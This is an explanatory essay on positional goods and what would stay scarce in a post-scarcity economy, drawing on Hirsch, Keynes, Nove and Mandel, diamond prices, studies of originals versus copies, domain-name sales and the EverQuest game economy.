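# Positional goods in a post-scarcity economy: queues, rationing and the limits of abundance

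## What post-scarcity and positional goods mean

In a post-scarcity economy, producers can make most goods at almost no cost, whoever owns the machines. A positional good is something scarce that nobody can supply much more of without spoiling it, such as a house on a particular beach, a painting by a dead master or the top post in a ministry. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Positional goods matter to any forecast of plenty because they would stay scarce even when most other goods cost almost nothing to make.

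Such forecasts are old. Karl Marx based his idea of communism on one, and progress in artificial intelligence and robotics has brought them back into the news. In September 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told the state-owned China Media Group that humanoid robots might produce more goods and services than people could consume, and that it was "not clear to me that money will even matter" (Fore, *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, 2026). Musk has made similar predictions for years while pushing back the date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks money will still matter in a decade, according to IBTimes UK (*Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia*, 2026). The investor Vinod Khosla accepts the forecast for 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, 2026).

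Musk's own example was robots building a castle for anyone who wants one. Robots can quarry and lay the stone, but they cannot make another hill above the same river.

### Cheap to make, and enough for everyone

Economists call a good scarce if, at a price of zero, people would want more of it than is available. Suppose a bay has ten beach houses and 400 households would move into one at no charge. Excess demand is the number of units people want at a given price minus the number available, so at a price of zero it is 390. A rent of £20,000 a year might cut the number of interested households to 60. At £50,000 exactly ten remain, so £50,000 is the market-clearing price, at which the quantity wanted equals the quantity available. If building and upkeep cost each owner the equivalent of £5,000 a year, the other £45,000 is scarcity rent, which is income the owner receives only because the houses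 are few.

Let D(p) be the number of units people want at price p, S the number available and c the cost of supplying one. Excess demand is D(p) − S. The market-clearing price p* solves D(p*) = S, and scarcity rent per unit is p* − c. A good is abundant if there is enough to meet everyone's demand at a price of zero, which means D(0) ≤ S. It is cheap to produce if c is low, whether or not it is abundant.

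If robots build and maintain the houses for free, the cost c falls to zero, but 400 households still want the ten houses. If the tenants bid as before, the rent stays at £50,000 and each owner keeps all of it, so the scarcity rent on each house rises by £5,000 and no additional family lives by the sea. Cheap production leads to abundance only if supply can grow enough to meet demand at a price of zero, and whoever controls the supply lets it grow.

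A good can also be abundant without being cheap to make. *In Defence of Socialist Planning* (Mandel, 1986) quotes Alec Nove, an economist who specialised in the Soviet Union and who used tap water in Scottish towns as his model of an abundant good. Reservoirs, pipes and purification take labour, but the towns had enough water for every household purpose, so they did not need to ration it by price.

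### Whether wants run out

How much people would take if goods were free depends on whether their wants have a limit. John Maynard Keynes thought the important ones do. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher a century later. If there were no major wars or large rise in population, he thought the struggle for subsistence, which he called the economic problem, might by then be solved or within sight of solution.

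Keynes's conclusion depends on dividing needs into two classes. Absolute needs are those we feel regardless of other people's situation. Relative needs are those we feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". Keynes granted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn their energies to non-economic purposes. The rest of his argument is based on absolute needs. He treated the remaining appetite for wealth largely as a moral matter, and looked forward to a time when people would consider the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

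Keynes sorted needs by motive, which misses the scarcity of beach houses. A family that wants to swim before breakfast wants a beach house whatever the neighbours own. The need is therefore absolute by Keynes's test, even though ten houses cannot hold 400 families.

Half a century later, in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), Nove defined abundance as "a sufficiency to meet requirements at zero price", such that no reasonable person would seek more of anything, "or at least of anything reproducible". Nove argued that people in such an economy would have no reason to compete for goods or commit property crime, but did not believe that any economy would reach this point. In a hostile review, *Abundance is Feasible*, the Socialist Party of Great Britain quoted Nove's view that enough for all at zero price, over fifty years and worldwide, was "surely far-fetched", although demand for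 particular products might well reach its limit.

Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist, replied that the Scottish example supported a broader conclusion than Nove drew from it. Scottish towns gave water away even though labour was scarce there, as it was everywhere else, so a society can make one good free before it reaches general plenty. Mandel argued that this was possible because household demand for water had stopped responding to price. Free supply wastes a little water, but meters, inspectors and bills would cost more than the waste. He expected one good after another to reach that condition as societies grew richer, and thought that people's behaviour in general would change once 60 or 75 per cent of consumer goods and services were free.

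As evidence, Mandel pointed to the richest countries, where consumption per head of bread, potatoes and rice was falling. Consumption of food and clothing as a whole was levelling off too, measured in calories, square metres of cloth and pairs of shoes. The gluttony that followed wartime shortages in continental Europe lasted less than twenty years before people began to eat less for their health.

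These are all measures of quantity. In *Markets and Socialism*, Nove replied that variety and quality matter too. Thousands of kinds of footwear exist because people choose differently, and somebody has to end up with the cheaper cuts of meat. Mandel had proposed asking people what they need. Nove objected that their answers would add up to more than the available means could supply, and would not show how strongly each person wants a thing, which willingness to pay does show, though imperfectly.

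Nearly free production would settle much of this dispute in Mandel's favour. If machines can make good shoes as easily as bad ones, anyone who wants good shoes can afford them. Nove's verdict was largely a forecast of output, and both he and Mandel wrote when full automation seemed far off.

The disputants disagreed less than they seemed to about goods that machines cannot make. Nove exempted non-reproducible goods from his definition. The Socialist Party's reviewer, who thought Nove far too gloomy, conceded that a piece of land can hold a factory or a playing field but not both, and that people would still have to choose between such uses. Mandel expected exclusive Bahamas beaches and Old Masters to stay scarce, and kept money for distributing "nonessential" goods. This scarcity did not trouble him much, since millionaires do not kill each other every day over beaches, and most motorists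 do not scrimp for a Rolls-Royce, although many would like one.

That last observation is weaker than it seems, because most people can't afford a Rolls-Royce and so never compete for one. Their calm shows only that they have adjusted to this. The test of abundance depends on how many people would ask for the car if it were free, which their calm does not show.

### What growth cannot supply

The British economist Roy Harrod distinguished the two sorts of goods in a short 1958 essay on whether economic growth could ever leave everyone satisfied. He called satisfactions that an economy can extend to everyone democratic wealth. Oligarchic wealth consists of satisfactions that a minority enjoys and that "could never in any circumstances whatever be made available to the majority" (quoted in Tyssedal 2025, *What is a positional good?*). His examples of oligarchic wealth were a home in the most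 desirable part of New York, fine old masterpieces, and mansions with private parks, which require a large staff.

The mansion shows that the line between oligarchic and democratic wealth can move. Harrod classed it as oligarchic because not everyone can employ a household of servants. Competent robots would do the servants' work, at least for people who do not insist on human staff, and a good part of Musk's castle would then become democratic wealth. The most desirable part of New York would remain oligarchic.

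Hirsch adopted Harrod's distinction and asked what limits supply. He defined the material economy as output "amenable to continued increase in productivity per unit of labor input", which includes physical goods and any service that machines can take over without the customer noticing a loss of quality. Scarcity in the material economy is only a limit on what is available at present. Mandel's *The Myth of Market Socialism* attributes the queues outside Soviet shops to planners' underinvestment in transport, distribution and farming. If that is correct, the queues reflected this kind of scarcity, and more investment would have shortened them.

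Hirsch's positional economy covers anything whose scarcity is absolute or socially imposed, or that gets crowded as more people use it.

Physical scarcity is the plainest. Natural landscapes and Old Masters exist in a certain quantity, and no amount of labour adds to it.

In direct social scarcity, people enjoy a good because few others have it. A manufacturer could make any number of a given status symbol, but each additional one reduces the status that earlier buyers paid for. Hirsch traced this to envy, emulation and pride.

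In incidental social scarcity, people want the good for itself rather than from such motives, but other users get in the way. Traffic slows as more cars join a road, and a suburb loses its access to the countryside when developers build another suburb beyond it. A resort valued for being little known loses that appeal once enough people visit, even if the beach is just as beautiful. Hirsch also included leadership, because he thought shared command was less enjoyable than sole command.

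These kinds overlap. Physical rarity often makes an object usable as a status symbol, and a change of fashion can make an object scarce that nobody wanted a year earlier. Positional goods are not always luxuries. Donald Hirsch, Fred's son, gave the example of the right to emit carbon when he reflected on the book a quarter of a century later in *Note Biografiche*. If governments agreed on a permanent ceiling on emissions, emission rights would become positional, and poor countries need them to produce essentials.

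### Three meanings of one term

Hirsch never gave a compact definition, and later writers have filled the gap in different ways. Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, reconstructed one from Hirsch's book: positional goods are "scarce goods that are fixed or near-fixed in supply". The limit on supply may hold only if quality is to stay the same, since builders can fit more houses into a suburb by making it a worse place to live. It may also hold only in the short or medium term, since a new road can relieve congestion on an old one. The good must also be scarce. Seawater is fixed in supply but doesn't count, because nobody goes short of it. Finally, there must be no close substitute in easier supply.

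On this reading, "positional" refers to how people obtain such goods. If two homes in an attractive district come up for sale, they go to the two buyers able and willing to pay the most, so a buyer's chances depend on their position in the distribution of income and wealth. For attractive jobs, the applicant's position in the distribution of qualifications matters instead, which is why candidates for the same posts spend longer and longer in education. This competition arises whenever more people want a good than can have it, even if nobody cares about status.

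The American economist Robert Frank, whose usage prevails in the social sciences, instead calls a good positional if its value "depends relatively heavily on how it compares with other goods" in its category. Housing, suits and schools are examples. Frank has used the idea mainly to explain races in which everyone spends more and nobody gets ahead, but comparison can also affect a good's value without rivalry. A pair of headphones, for example, may give its owner less pleasure once they have tried a better pair.

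The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift proposed a third meaning in 2006, under which a good is positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on how much of it they have compared with others. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which help a person win a contest but help less when opponents have more of them.

Popular summaries often confuse these meanings. *Social Limits to Growth* (Lucas and Jackson, 2017), an essay marking the fortieth anniversary of Hirsch's book, lists a beautiful view among the goods that are useful because not everyone has them. Some owners may value a view for that reason, but others like looking at the sea, and their view is still positional in Hirsch's sense. Goods that people value partly because others lack them are better called status goods, and only some positional goods are status goods.

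Tyssedal argues that Hirsch's meaning is the most basic, and tests it on Brighouse and Swift's claim that people with less education benefit, at least in some respect, when education is taken away from those who have the most. Imagine ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three best educated. If the gaps between candidates shrink but the order stays the same, the same three people win. If everyone ends up equally educated, employers must find another way to fill the three jobs. Education matters in this contest because the jobs are few, and a definition based only on how education is distributed leaves that out. The argument is convincing for jobs but carries over less easily to legal representation, where, as Tyssedal concedes, what is at stake is a favourable judgment, which is not a scarce good in any ordinary sense.

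Whether positional goods would survive in a post-scarcity economy depends on which meaning one picks. Two cases to compare are one of the ten beach houses and a famous mechanical watch that machines can now copy exactly for free.

The house remains positional in Hirsch's sense, because free construction doesn't create more shoreline. Everyone who admired the watch's workmanship can now have one, so for them it belongs to the material economy, but copying removes the rarity that other buyers wanted.

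In Frank's sense, the watch is a clearer example of a positional good than the house, whose status depends on whether its owner values it for the sea or for how it compares with the other nine houses. Free copying would end the watch's value as a mark of distinction, and people might then compare something else, perhaps certificates showing which watches the original maker assembled. Brighouse and Swift's definition gives much the same result for buyers who want to stand out, because a watch that everyone owns puts nobody ahead. The family that swims before breakfast still gets as much from its house as before, whatever its place among owners of houses.

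Positional goods in Hirsch's sense persist in a post-scarcity economy almost by definition, which leaves the question of who gets them. Whether they persist in Frank's sense depends on how people behave, because free production can remove the distinction from anything it can copy but cannot stop people from making comparisons. The two concepts overlap at the top of any ranking, where the number of places is, in Frank's words, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic".

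Whether a good remains scarce and whether it still confers rank are therefore separate questions for every good that nearly free production might affect. The beach house would be scarce even in a society where no one cared about rank. The copied watch is no longer scarce, and it confers rank only if people can tell which one is the original and still care.

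## Which goods stay scarce when production costs almost nothing

In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) imagine an "all you can want machine" that produces any good or service on request at no cost. At first only some people have one. Later everyone does, perhaps because the machine can copy itself or because a benevolent government gives one to every citizen who asks. The price of anything it makes then falls to zero, and firms have no reason to sell what people can get at home.

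Alfano and Maffettone asked whether anyone would still work in such a world. The thought experiment also helps to classify goods, because some requests would fail even if everyone owned the machine, and they would fail for different reasons.

### What the machine cannot make

Even when houses cost almost nothing to build, building more of them does not add plots beside a bay. A site is defined by its position relative to other things, such as water, a station or hills, and geography limits how many plots can share that position. Only so many flats can overlook Central Park in Manhattan. Builders can add some by going higher, but each new tower blocks the view from other flats.

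Technology can ease the scarcity of good locations more than one might expect. In the early 2000s a developer in Dubai built Palm Jumeirah, an artificial island made of dredged sand, which added tens of kilometres of shoreline to the city. If robots did such work for nothing, warm countries might have waterfront for everyone who wanted it. Faster transport brings more land within half an hour of a city centre, which lowers the rent on land that was already close. A virtual view can serve any number of viewers, unless its owner restricts access, as sellers of domain names and game items do. But none of this adds plots to an existing bay, and new land in front of the houses there would spoil their view, so the scarcity rent on those sites falls only as far as buyers accept substitutes.

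Uncrowded use is limited by how many people a place can take before they spoil it for each other or damage the place itself. The French government closed the painted cave of Lascaux to the public in 1963 because visitors' breath was damaging the paintings. A replica of its main halls opened nearby in 1983, and if construction were free, people could build as many replicas as they wanted. That would give everyone room to look at the paintings, but it wouldn't help people who want to stand where the painters stood. On roads, self-driving cars could travel closer together, fitting more traffic into the same lanes. Longer lives would increase crowding because more people would be alive at once, unless births fell to match.

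Technology cannot add places at the top of a ranking. One player wins the women's singles at Wimbledon each year, however well the others play. Organisers can create new contests, and those titles are worth something if people follow them. Human titles also survive when machines play better. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, but humans still compete with each other for the world championship.

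Longer lives would make senior posts scarcer if people kept them for longer. If each holder stays for twenty years, five people can hold a post in a century, but if each stays for fifty, only two can.

A particular person's time is limited because days are finite and nobody can be in two places at once. A cellist who is awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 hours a year. If a million admirers each wanted an hour alone with her, she would need 171 years, even without practising. All of them can hear her recordings, and software might imitate her conversation well enough for some. Robots could do her housework. Longer life would give her more hours in total but hardly any more this year. Alfano and Maffettone argue that this limit matters even to people who could live for ever, because accidents can still happen and circumstances change. Venice, for example, may sink before an immortal gets round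 to visiting it.

Original artworks stay scarce because their history cannot be reproduced. A machine could copy every brushstroke of a Vermeer, but it could not make a picture that Vermeer painted in seventeenth-century Delft, and only about three dozen of those survive. Technology can only change which pictures we attribute to him, by exposing forgeries or authenticating new finds. People might still compete for the originals if anyone could have a perfect copy, depending on why they want them.

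### Luxuries that were rare because they were costly

Many luxuries are rare for reasons other than these limits. Alfano and Maffettone mention a Prada sneaker that sells for €870 and differs from cheaper shoes of similar quality mainly in its logo. Free copying would end the distinction of both the sneaker and the famous watch. A luxury kept rare only by high production costs would be even more vulnerable.

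Aluminium lost its prestige when it became cheap to produce. It is the most common metal in the earth's crust, but for much of the nineteenth century extracting it from ore was very expensive. When builders put a small aluminium pyramid on top of the Washington Monument in 1884, the metal cost about as much as silver. Two years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to extract it with an electric current. Within about a decade it sold for less than a dollar a pound, and manufacturers later used it for saucepans and drinks cans.

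Diamonds are a harder case because some buyers care where a stone comes from. Factories, mostly in China and India, now grow diamonds that are chemically and physically identical to mined ones. The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges*, summarising an investigation by the product-review site Wirecutter, puts output of jewellery-quality lab-grown stones at about six million carats in 2020 and more than sixty million in 2025.

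Wholesale prices of lab-grown diamonds have fallen by 96 per cent since 2018 on the industry analyst Edahn Golan's index, according to JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Wholesale Prices Are in Freefall; Retail Margins May Be Next* (2026). The Jerusalem Post dates a fall of the same size from 2020. Prices fell by 26 per cent in 2025 alone. In the first quarter of 2026, a three-carat stone of the best colour and near-flawless clarity cost $126 a carat wholesale, or $378 in all. Retailers add over 80 per cent to the wholesale price.

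Large lab-grown diamonds have lost value fastest. INSTORE's *The Q2 2026 LGD Wholesale Price List* (2026) reports that the wholesale price of round two-carat stones fell by 20 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while that of one-carat stones rose by 1 per cent. Larger stones once had the widest wholesale margins, so their prices had further to fall. Size also made a diamond conspicuous, but it reveals little about the wearer's income when a jeweller can buy a three-carat stone for $378.

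Couples have used the lower prices to buy bigger stones. The Knot's *Real Weddings Study 2026* (2026) surveyed 10,474 American couples who married in 2025, recruited through the company's own wedding sites. Laboratory-grown centre stones accounted for 61 per cent of their engagement rings, up 239 per cent since 2020, which implies a share of about 18 per cent then. Rings with laboratory-grown stones averaged $4,300 and two carats, against $7,000 and 1.6 carats for rings with natural stones. Between 2024 and 2025 the average price of a ring fell from $5,200 to $4,600, while the average stone grew from 1.7 to 1.9 carats, according to Rapaport's *Lab-Grown ‘Taking Over’ Engagement-Ring Spending* (2026).

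Natural stones have lost about half their value too. *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (Randall, 2026) gives the average price of a standard one-carat stone as $8,007 in September 2021 and about $3,898 five years later. Laboratory-grown stones are only part of the reason. According to Miningmx's *Anglo’s diamond pain deepens as prices sink 32%* (2026), Anglo American, which controls De Beers, also blamed the Middle East conflict and a weak economy for the fall in the first half of 2026, though its chief executive said that laboratory-grown stones were hurting demand for cheaper natural ones. The 32 per cent in that headline exaggerates the fall, because De Beers was selling off stock at a discount and more of what it sold was of low value. IDEX's *Are Diamond Prices Really Rising?* gives the drop in the company's price index as 16 per cent.

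The top of the diamond market has held up better than the rest. De Beers reports rising prices for natural stones above two carats, though it has an interest in saying so. In September 2026 a London auction house estimated an 8.03-carat blue diamond at $2 million to $2.6 million. Laboratories also make stones above two carats, so size alone cannot explain why natural ones have held their value. Buyers of natural stones seem to want a diamond that was mined.

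The price gap between natural and laboratory-grown diamonds roughly measures how much buyers value origin. In 2026 the average one-carat stone cost $792 at retail if laboratory-grown and $4,661 if natural, The Jerusalem Post reports. Anyone who wants the sparkle can have it for $792, so most of the remaining $3,869 must pay for the stone's origin or its hoped-for resale value. Resale matters because laboratory-grown stones have almost no second-hand market. A New York dealer told JCK about a client who had paid a large retailer $25,000 for a ring with a five-carat laboratory-grown stone in the early 2020s and could resell only the mounting.

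Some buyers who care about a stone's origin prefer laboratory-grown to mined. Forty per cent of couples surveyed by The Knot said it was important to them that their stone was laboratory-grown.

Diamonds are well on the way to joining Hirsch's material economy for people who want a brilliant stone and don't mind whether it was mined. Mined diamonds remain scarce, but in the ordinary sizes part of that scarcity is deliberate. In July 2026 De Beers announced that it would stop production at its Venetia mine in South Africa for more than two years to hold back supply.

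### Copies and originals

If factory-made diamonds can make natural origin irrelevant to most buyers of engagement rings, perfect copies might make a painting's origin irrelevant too. The philosopher Gregory Currie offers the strongest version of this objection. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* summarises his transferability thesis, which holds that an original and a copy differ aesthetically only if someone can perceive a difference between them. If Currie is right, a free, indistinguishable copy of a Vermeer would give its owner everything of aesthetic value in the original. Only people who wanted the original for other reasons would then bid for it.

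Psychologists have tested whether people want something from an original that a duplicate lacks. In the five experiments George Newman and Paul Bloom ran for *Art and authenticity* (2012), participants read about an object and its duplicate. Newman and Bloom considered two explanations for the value of originals. People might prize the creative act behind a work, or they might feel that the artist's touch left something in it, much as fans prize a jacket that a singer wore.

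Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes two of the experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the scene independently, and they gave the pictures similar values. The other half read that the second artist had copied the first painting, and they valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high. In the last experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more highly if the sculptor had worked on it by hand instead of relying on machinery, but the method made far less difference to the value of the furniture.

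The first experiment helps answer a question that *The Vanity of Small Differences* raises about whether people prize originals for being unique or for how they came about. Every participant read that only one of each painting existed, so the copy was as rare as the original. People still valued it less, so its history must have mattered. Rarity also mattered, since in the sculpture experiment the effect of the artist's hand was stronger when he had made only one piece.

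A later study, *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014), used an imagined device similar to Alfano and Maffettone's machine. It asked 241 adults in the United States and India to suppose that physicists could duplicate any object with this device. Each person considered either a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They estimated the market value of the original and the duplicate, and said how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the three answers into a score out of 100.

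| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

*Average scores in the first experiment by Gjersoe and colleagues.*

Both groups scored every original above its copy, although the Indian group's gap for the sweater was small enough to be chance. The groups marked down copies of the bone and the rock by similar amounts, but the Americans cared much more about having the original painting and sweater, whose value comes from a particular person. Gjersoe and colleagues attribute this to Americans' more individualist culture. They repeated the experiment with 609 new participants, replacing Kennedy with each person's favourite living celebrity and giving all the originals the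 same market value. This time the Indian group also valued the original sweater above its copy, but the American gap was again wider for both the sweater and the painting.

These scores are a poor guide to prices. The respondents spent no money and marked their estimates on a scale that ended at the original's stated market value, which probably raised their answers. Each of them also imagined a single duplicate. If every home had a free duplicating machine, the market price of a copy would be zero, however much its owner enjoyed it. The study does support two more modest conclusions. Many people want the original even when they accept that the copy is identical, and how many do depends on the culture and the kind of object. Demand for originals can therefore vary even though their supply is fixed.

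People seem to care much less about originals when an object is merely useful. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a small study by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith, in which 37 undergraduates read about a student who made either an artwork or a tool, which was then exactly duplicated and destroyed. Participants were less willing to treat the duplicate as a continuation of the original if it was an artwork, though more willing if the artist had made the duplicate himself. Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy* similarly reports that people judge the identity of art objects somewhat as they judge the identity of persons. In the six experiments in *Mind in the Object*, people valued handmade objects and originals more highly when the object had a symbolic meaning and its maker seemed to control what it expressed. A hammer usually meets neither condition,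 so if copies were free, few people would compete for the original.

Originals would still be scarce even if Currie's thesis were true. A perfect copy would satisfy people who want the picture on their wall, and the price of the original might fall considerably once they stopped bidding. People who want the object that Vermeer handled would still want the original.

In each of the experiments, the researchers told participants which object was the original, but these buyers have to find out for themselves. *The Disciples at Emmaus* passed for a Vermeer until the forger Han van Meegeren was exposed as its painter. Its value then collapsed overnight, as Jarrett recounts, although the painting itself had not changed. If a duplicator made perfect copies, inspection could not identify the original, and a buyer would have to rely on records of who had owned the picture and where it had been. If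 somebody mixed the original with its copies and the records were lost, it would still exist, but nobody could knowingly buy it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes tasks cheap to carry out, income throughout the economy will shift to whatever remains scarce, including cryptographic provenance (digital records of origin that are hard to forge). Their argument is theoretical and mostly concerns checking the work of AI systems, but it applies readily to paintings, and to natural diamonds, whose price depends on buyers knowing that they came from a mine.

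### Whether status would move to human time

Alfano and Maffettone treat status as an informal ranking, in which one person can rise only if another falls. People cannot buy status directly, but they can try to improve their standing by buying things that others notice. Once a machine supplies everything, its products no longer impress anybody, so buyers who care about rank would turn to what is still scarce. Alfano and Maffettone think this would above all be human time. These buyers would want goods made and services performed by people, so the demand for human work would survive.

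Alfano and Maffettone also explain how such workers could be paid. Nobody would work in return for goods that the machine provides free, so buyers would mostly have to offer their own time. A potter who wants singing lessons will rarely find a singer who wants pots, so people would still need money and a labour market. Alfano and Maffettone expect this work to pay more than the workers' productivity alone would justify, because people would have more to spend on status and little else to buy.

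Handmade goods may stay scarce even when production costs almost nothing. Machines have long made shirts and furniture more cheaply than people can by hand, and the handmade versions became luxuries instead of disappearing.

Human time would compete with other scarce goods for the spending of people who want to stand out. Alfano and Maffettone themselves cite Van Gogh's paintings as a status good in perfectly fixed supply, and the machine in the thought experiment could make neither those nor beach plots. If people bid for these instead of human services, their spending goes to the owners as scarcity rent and creates no work. The argument that demand for human time would preserve work could still hold, because the owners will want something in return. People with no painting or beach plot to trade have only their time to offer, and they can earn a living from it if owners want other people's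 services. It is hard to tell from a thought experiment whether owners would want enough of these services, especially if new free products draw people away from scarce goods.

Human time in general is not very rare. Eight billion people have 24 hours a day each, and a hand-knitted jumper does little for its wearer's rank if any neighbour could knit one. The time of people whom many others want to hire stays rare. Alfano and Maffettone accept that some people's time would be worth more than others'. Their argument shows that some paid work would survive, but most people might find few buyers for their time.

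Handmade goods, much like original paintings, confer status only while onlookers can tell them apart from imitations or trust a record of who made them. Alfano and Maffettone mention that the British shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt will embroider initials on shirts that are not handmade, so that they look as if they were. They offer this as evidence of how much people value a human touch, but it also shows how easily a machine can imitate it.

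The strongest reply supposes that the machine could copy human beings. Alfano and Maffettone raise this case and concede that their argument would then fail, since human time would no longer be scarce and could not signal status. They answer that their model needs something to remain scarce, and they set aside questions of personal identity. But those questions affect whether human time stays scarce. If admirers accept a copy of the cellist as the cellist herself, enough copies could give each of them an hour. If they see the copy as another person who plays just as well, the original cellist's hours are as scarce as before. The experiments on paintings suggest that many people would take the second view, although none of them involved copied people.

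Copying people would relieve the shortage of human time less than copying cellos would relieve a shortage of cellos. Each copy would add another 24 hours a day but would also want other people's time and attention. If the copies could spend their hours as they liked, the hours available per person would not rise.

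## Scarcity created on purpose where copies are free

A rough version of Alfano and Maffettone's machine already exists for computer files. Anyone with a laptop can copy a song, a photograph or a program at almost no cost, and the copy is as good as the original. Yet some digital goods are expensive, such as a web address that sold for $70 million in April 2025.

Some digital items have to be scarce for a system to work, while others are scarce because a company chose to make only a few. Links work only if each web address has one holder, since a link to a shared address might open either site. But if a game company gave every player the rarest sword in its game, the software would run as before. Invitation codes for new AI products can fall in between, since a company may be short of computing power and also want publicity.

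### Names with one holder

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A single list at the top of its hierarchy, called the root, records who runs .com. The operator of .com records who holds each name ending in .com, and each holder controls the names beneath their own.

The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explains why two holders cannot share a name. Software that looks up a name accepts the first set of records it receives and cannot tell whether someone else has published different ones. If rival organisations ran separate roots, customers of different internet providers could click on the same link and arrive at different sites. The board, which oversees the internet's technical design, also considered dividing names between two authorities, one for names with an odd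 number of characters and one for names with an even number. Each name would still have one holder, so the two authorities would in effect be keeping a single list.

A domain name has to be unique only as a whole. There can be only one ai.com, but other people can hold ai.org and ai.net, and new endings add to the supply. The ending .ai, which belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla, passed a million registrations in January 2026, according to SIDN's *Global Domain Report 2026* (2026).

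The previous owner of ai.com had bought the domain because the letters were the owner's initials. Jackson, in *The Lowdown*, a column for domain traders, reports that Kris Marszalek, the head of the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com, bought it for $70 million in a deal that closed in April 2025. The asking price had been $100 million, and Marszalek paid in cryptocurrency. The sale price became public only in February 2026. Jackson gives the previous record as $30 million, for Voice.com in 2019, although ForkLog mentions a $49.7 million purchase of CarInsurance.com in 2010. There was still only one ai.com after the boom in artificial intelligence, so the rise in its value came entirely from demand.

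Most domain names are worth little. SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl ending, puts the median resale price at $800, up from $550. Short names sell for far more. CircleID's *.com Domain Sales Reach Record $93.3 Million as .ai Volume Falls 82%* uses records from Escrow.com, a service that holds buyers' money until a sale is complete. In the third quarter of 2026, the median three-letter .com name sold for $371,200 and the median four-letter one for $5,000. There are 17,576 possible three-letter names and 456,976 possible four-letter ones, so three-letter names are 26 times as scarce, and their median price was about 74 times as high. Only 15 three-letter names were sold, though, so that median could easily change.

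Buyers accept substitutes if enough other people recognise them. The median .ai name made of one English word sold for $43,000 in the same quarter, close to the $45,000 for a comparable .com name. But total .ai sales fell from $37.7 million to $6.9 million, after an unusually busy spring. Slovenia's domain ending, .si, also stands for "super intelligence". Escrow.com recorded nine .si deals in the first nine months of 2026 and 91 between 26 September and 10 November, though it does not claim to know why.

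Businesses buy most of the expensive names because a memorable address brings customers. The prices are therefore poor evidence of what people would give for a name if they had nothing to sell.

Social networks also need unique user names, because a message to @anna has to reach one account, but they have more flexibility than the domain name system. Until 2023 the chat service Discord let thousands of people share a name by adding a different four-digit number to each. X, formerly Twitter, keeps names unique and has begun to sell some that inactive users left behind. It announced a marketplace for them in October 2025, according to Engadget's *X's handle marketplace will sell some 'rare' usernames for millions of dollars*. In November it opened the marketplace to everyone on its Premium+ and Premium Business tiers, which cost $40 and $200 a month, according to TechSpot.

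X subscribers can request many ordinary usernames, such as a first name joined to a surname, at no extra charge, but lose them if their subscription lapses for more than 30 days. For the most sought-after names, X charges a transfer price, typically between five and seven figures in dollars. Buyers cannot resell the name, and X can withdraw their licence to it at any time. These are X's asking prices, and they do not show how many people have paid them.

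The owner of ai.com received $70 million for the domain, but X itself collects the scarcity rent on its usernames. Usernames must be unique, so only one person can be @anna, and X decides who that is and whether she pays.

### Whether players want scarcity

In *Virtual Worlds* (2001), the economist Edward Castronova studied EverQuest, an online game in which almost all the scarcity was a design decision. A Sony company had launched the game in 1999, and some 400,000 people had accounts. Castronova spent four months in it. Each player controlled a character, or avatar, in a fantasy world called Norrath, killing monsters, selling the loot and slowly becoming stronger.

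Castronova treated Norrath as a country and estimated its wages and output. In August 2001 he posted a questionnaire online for 48 hours and announced it on two fan message boards. The 3,619 people who answered were probably keener than most players, so he weighted their answers to match the mix of characters he had counted on the game's servers. He took prices from auction websites, where players sold game money and accounts for dollars against Sony's wishes.

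Respondents reported the hours they had put into each character and the in-game value of its cash and equipment. On average, each extra hour was associated with another 319 platinum pieces, the game's currency. A platinum piece sold for slightly over one US cent in 616 currency auctions, so the implied wage was about $3.42 an hour. Respondents with real jobs earned an average of $20.74 an hour from them.

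Castronova estimated output from 651 auctions of characters, which implied that each level a character gained was worth about $13. By this measure, players together created about $15,000 of value an hour, or about $135 million a year. That came to $2,266 per person, roughly the same as Russia, although his other methods gave lower figures, the lowest close to Bulgaria's.

The comparison with Russia overstates Norrath's output per person, because the $2,266 figure divides output among only the 60,000 or so people who were in the game at any one moment. Divided among all 400,000 users, the same output comes to about $340 each. He totalled daily trade on one site, where dollar sales over a year came to about 3.5 per cent of estimated output. Even allowing for other sites, most players never received the prices at which he valued their work, and those prices would have dropped if everybody had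 tried to sell. Still, some people paid real money for database entries that Sony could have copied for nothing.

Castronova concluded that scarcity made the online game EverQuest fun. Earlier online worlds such as Alpha World were free, let anyone build without limit and gave every character the same abilities. Hundreds of thousands of users built a city in Alpha World, but most worlds of this sort closed or came to depend on donations, while EverQuest's players paid a monthly fee. EverQuest's characters started poor, could lose their powers by dying and had to compete for roles and equipment. Castronova thought scarcity was the only major difference between the two sorts of world. He found its appeal shocking, because economists assume that relaxing a constraint never makes people worse off.

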